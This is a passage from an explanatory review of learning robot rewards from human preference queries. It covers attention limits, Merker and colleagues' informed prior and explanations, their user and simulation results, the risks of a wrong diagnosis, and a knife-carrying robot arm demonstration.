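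Uneven attention can make a reward model learn the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, three options have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people choose the better option more than half the time in every pair. But they notice the difference between the second and third options much more readily than the other differences. A standard reward model fitted to these choices ranks the second option above the first.

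When attention is already low, halving it cuts the information in each answer to about a quarter. Xing concludes that choosing better questions can't make up for low attention. The mathematics applies to any comparison, but little direct evidence yet shows that low attention causes these problems in practice. Xing found patterns in 15,001 votes on chatbot answers that no single reward could produce, but combining the votes of many people on many prompts could also have produced them.

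Merker and colleagues try to increase the person's attention by naming the feature the robot is uncertain about and asking them to focus on it. Habibian and colleagues earlier chose questions that reveal what the robot has learned, but here the robot states its uncertainty in words. It then assumes that the answer depends only on the named feature and sets β to zero for all the others. If that feature is distance from the laptop, two motions at the same distance would make a useless question, however else they differed.

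A study with twelve people tested the informed prior and the explanations. Each person answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions, with either the ordinary or the informed prior, and with or without an explanation. The underspecified feature was distance from the laptop in one task and distance from a person in the other. Participants watched simulated motions on a screen because arbitrary motions by a physical arm would be unsafe, and a safety filter would have hidden the bad motions that people need to reject.

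Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly increased normalised reward after ten questions. Each alone helped by about the same amount, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions significantly easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Average workload was about 25 out of 100 without explanations and about 17 with them, whichever prior the robot used.

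This is stronger evidence for explanations than the study with demonstrations provides, but the setup was favourable. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct diagnosis, and a simulated person provided the initial demonstrations. Participants had assigned goals and watched three examples of good motions before answering any questions. They ranked the conditions with explanations higher on average, but the differences were not significant. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

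### Why explanations can hurt later

The problem that participant raised also appeared in the simulations. With one underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but normalised reward then peaked and began to fall. This happened because people who focus only on the laptop reveal nothing about how important it is relative to the other features.

The robot limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so increasing one weight can force the others down. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.9 on uprightness and 0 on laptop distance. If the answers raise the laptop distance weight to 0.8, the uprightness weight can be at most 0.6. The user's true weights might instead be 0.6 for laptop distance and 0.8 for uprightness. The following table compares two motions under each set of weights.

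| Motion | Laptop clearance | Uprightness | Reward with learned weights | Reward with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| K | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

The robot chooses J and tilts the cup to get farther from the laptop, although the user would prefer K. Asking the user to compare J and K could correct the mistake, but not if the robot also tells them to focus on the laptop, because they would then choose J.

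With two underspecified features, explanations did not cause this decline, possibly because people's answers still showed how they balanced the two features against each other. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should broaden its explanation as it becomes more certain, so that people consider the other features again. They leave to future work when the robot should do this and whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

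In simulation, adding correct explanations to the Bayesian baseline eventually made it worse in every setting, but in the user study, explanations made the robot with the ordinary prior significantly better. This is most likely because the simulated people paid equal attention to every feature when they had no explanation, so telling them to focus on one could only remove information. Real people may have missed the relevant difference without help. The user study ended after ten questions, so it is unclear whether the benefit would have lasted with more.

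### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The informed prior depends on a correct diagnosis. In some simulations, the robot wrongly diagnosed a well-taught feature, such as the cup's height above the table, as underspecified. It then discarded what it had correctly learned about that feature and began with a weight of zero. Its normalised reward started lower than with a correct diagnosis, and it had to ask questions to recover information the demonstrations had already provided.

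The opposite mistake could be more serious. If the robot classifies an underspecified feature as well taught, it keeps a misleading belief and is unlikely to ask about it. An explanation would make this worse by directing the person's attention elsewhere. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot also starts fairly confident that the feature's weight is close to zero. The method never revises its diagnosis as answers arrive, although Merker and colleagues suggest doing so as an extension. Answers that fit the current weights poorly could be one sign of a mistake, as they were in the earlier work on missing features.

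### Less physical effort, and a test with a knife

Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who answered questions with explanations rated physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for those who gave demonstrations with explanations in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The comparison, which involved different people in different experiments, shows that preference queries save physical effort but does not show that they save mental effort.

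Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned motions on a physical Franka arm that carried a knife through a kitchen. The arm had to avoid a stove and a cat, and keep the blade from pointing at the cat. All the learning took place in a simulated copy of the kitchen. After ten questions, the motions from the informed prior stayed away from both the stove and the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the Bayesian baseline, the knife passed closer to the stove or the cat when the demonstrations had neglected it. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the two methods produced similar motions, partly because the available motions varied so much in direction that informative comparisons were easy to find.

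For the stove, the two methods' motions looked more alike than one would expect from their normalised rewards. The feature measured the distance from the robot's hand to the centre of the cooktop, and the stove is large, so the hand could pass close to its edge and still score well. Someone watching the arm could see this, but the robot would have no reason to ask about it, because it had learned the right weight for a feature that did not quite measure what people meant by staying away from the stove.
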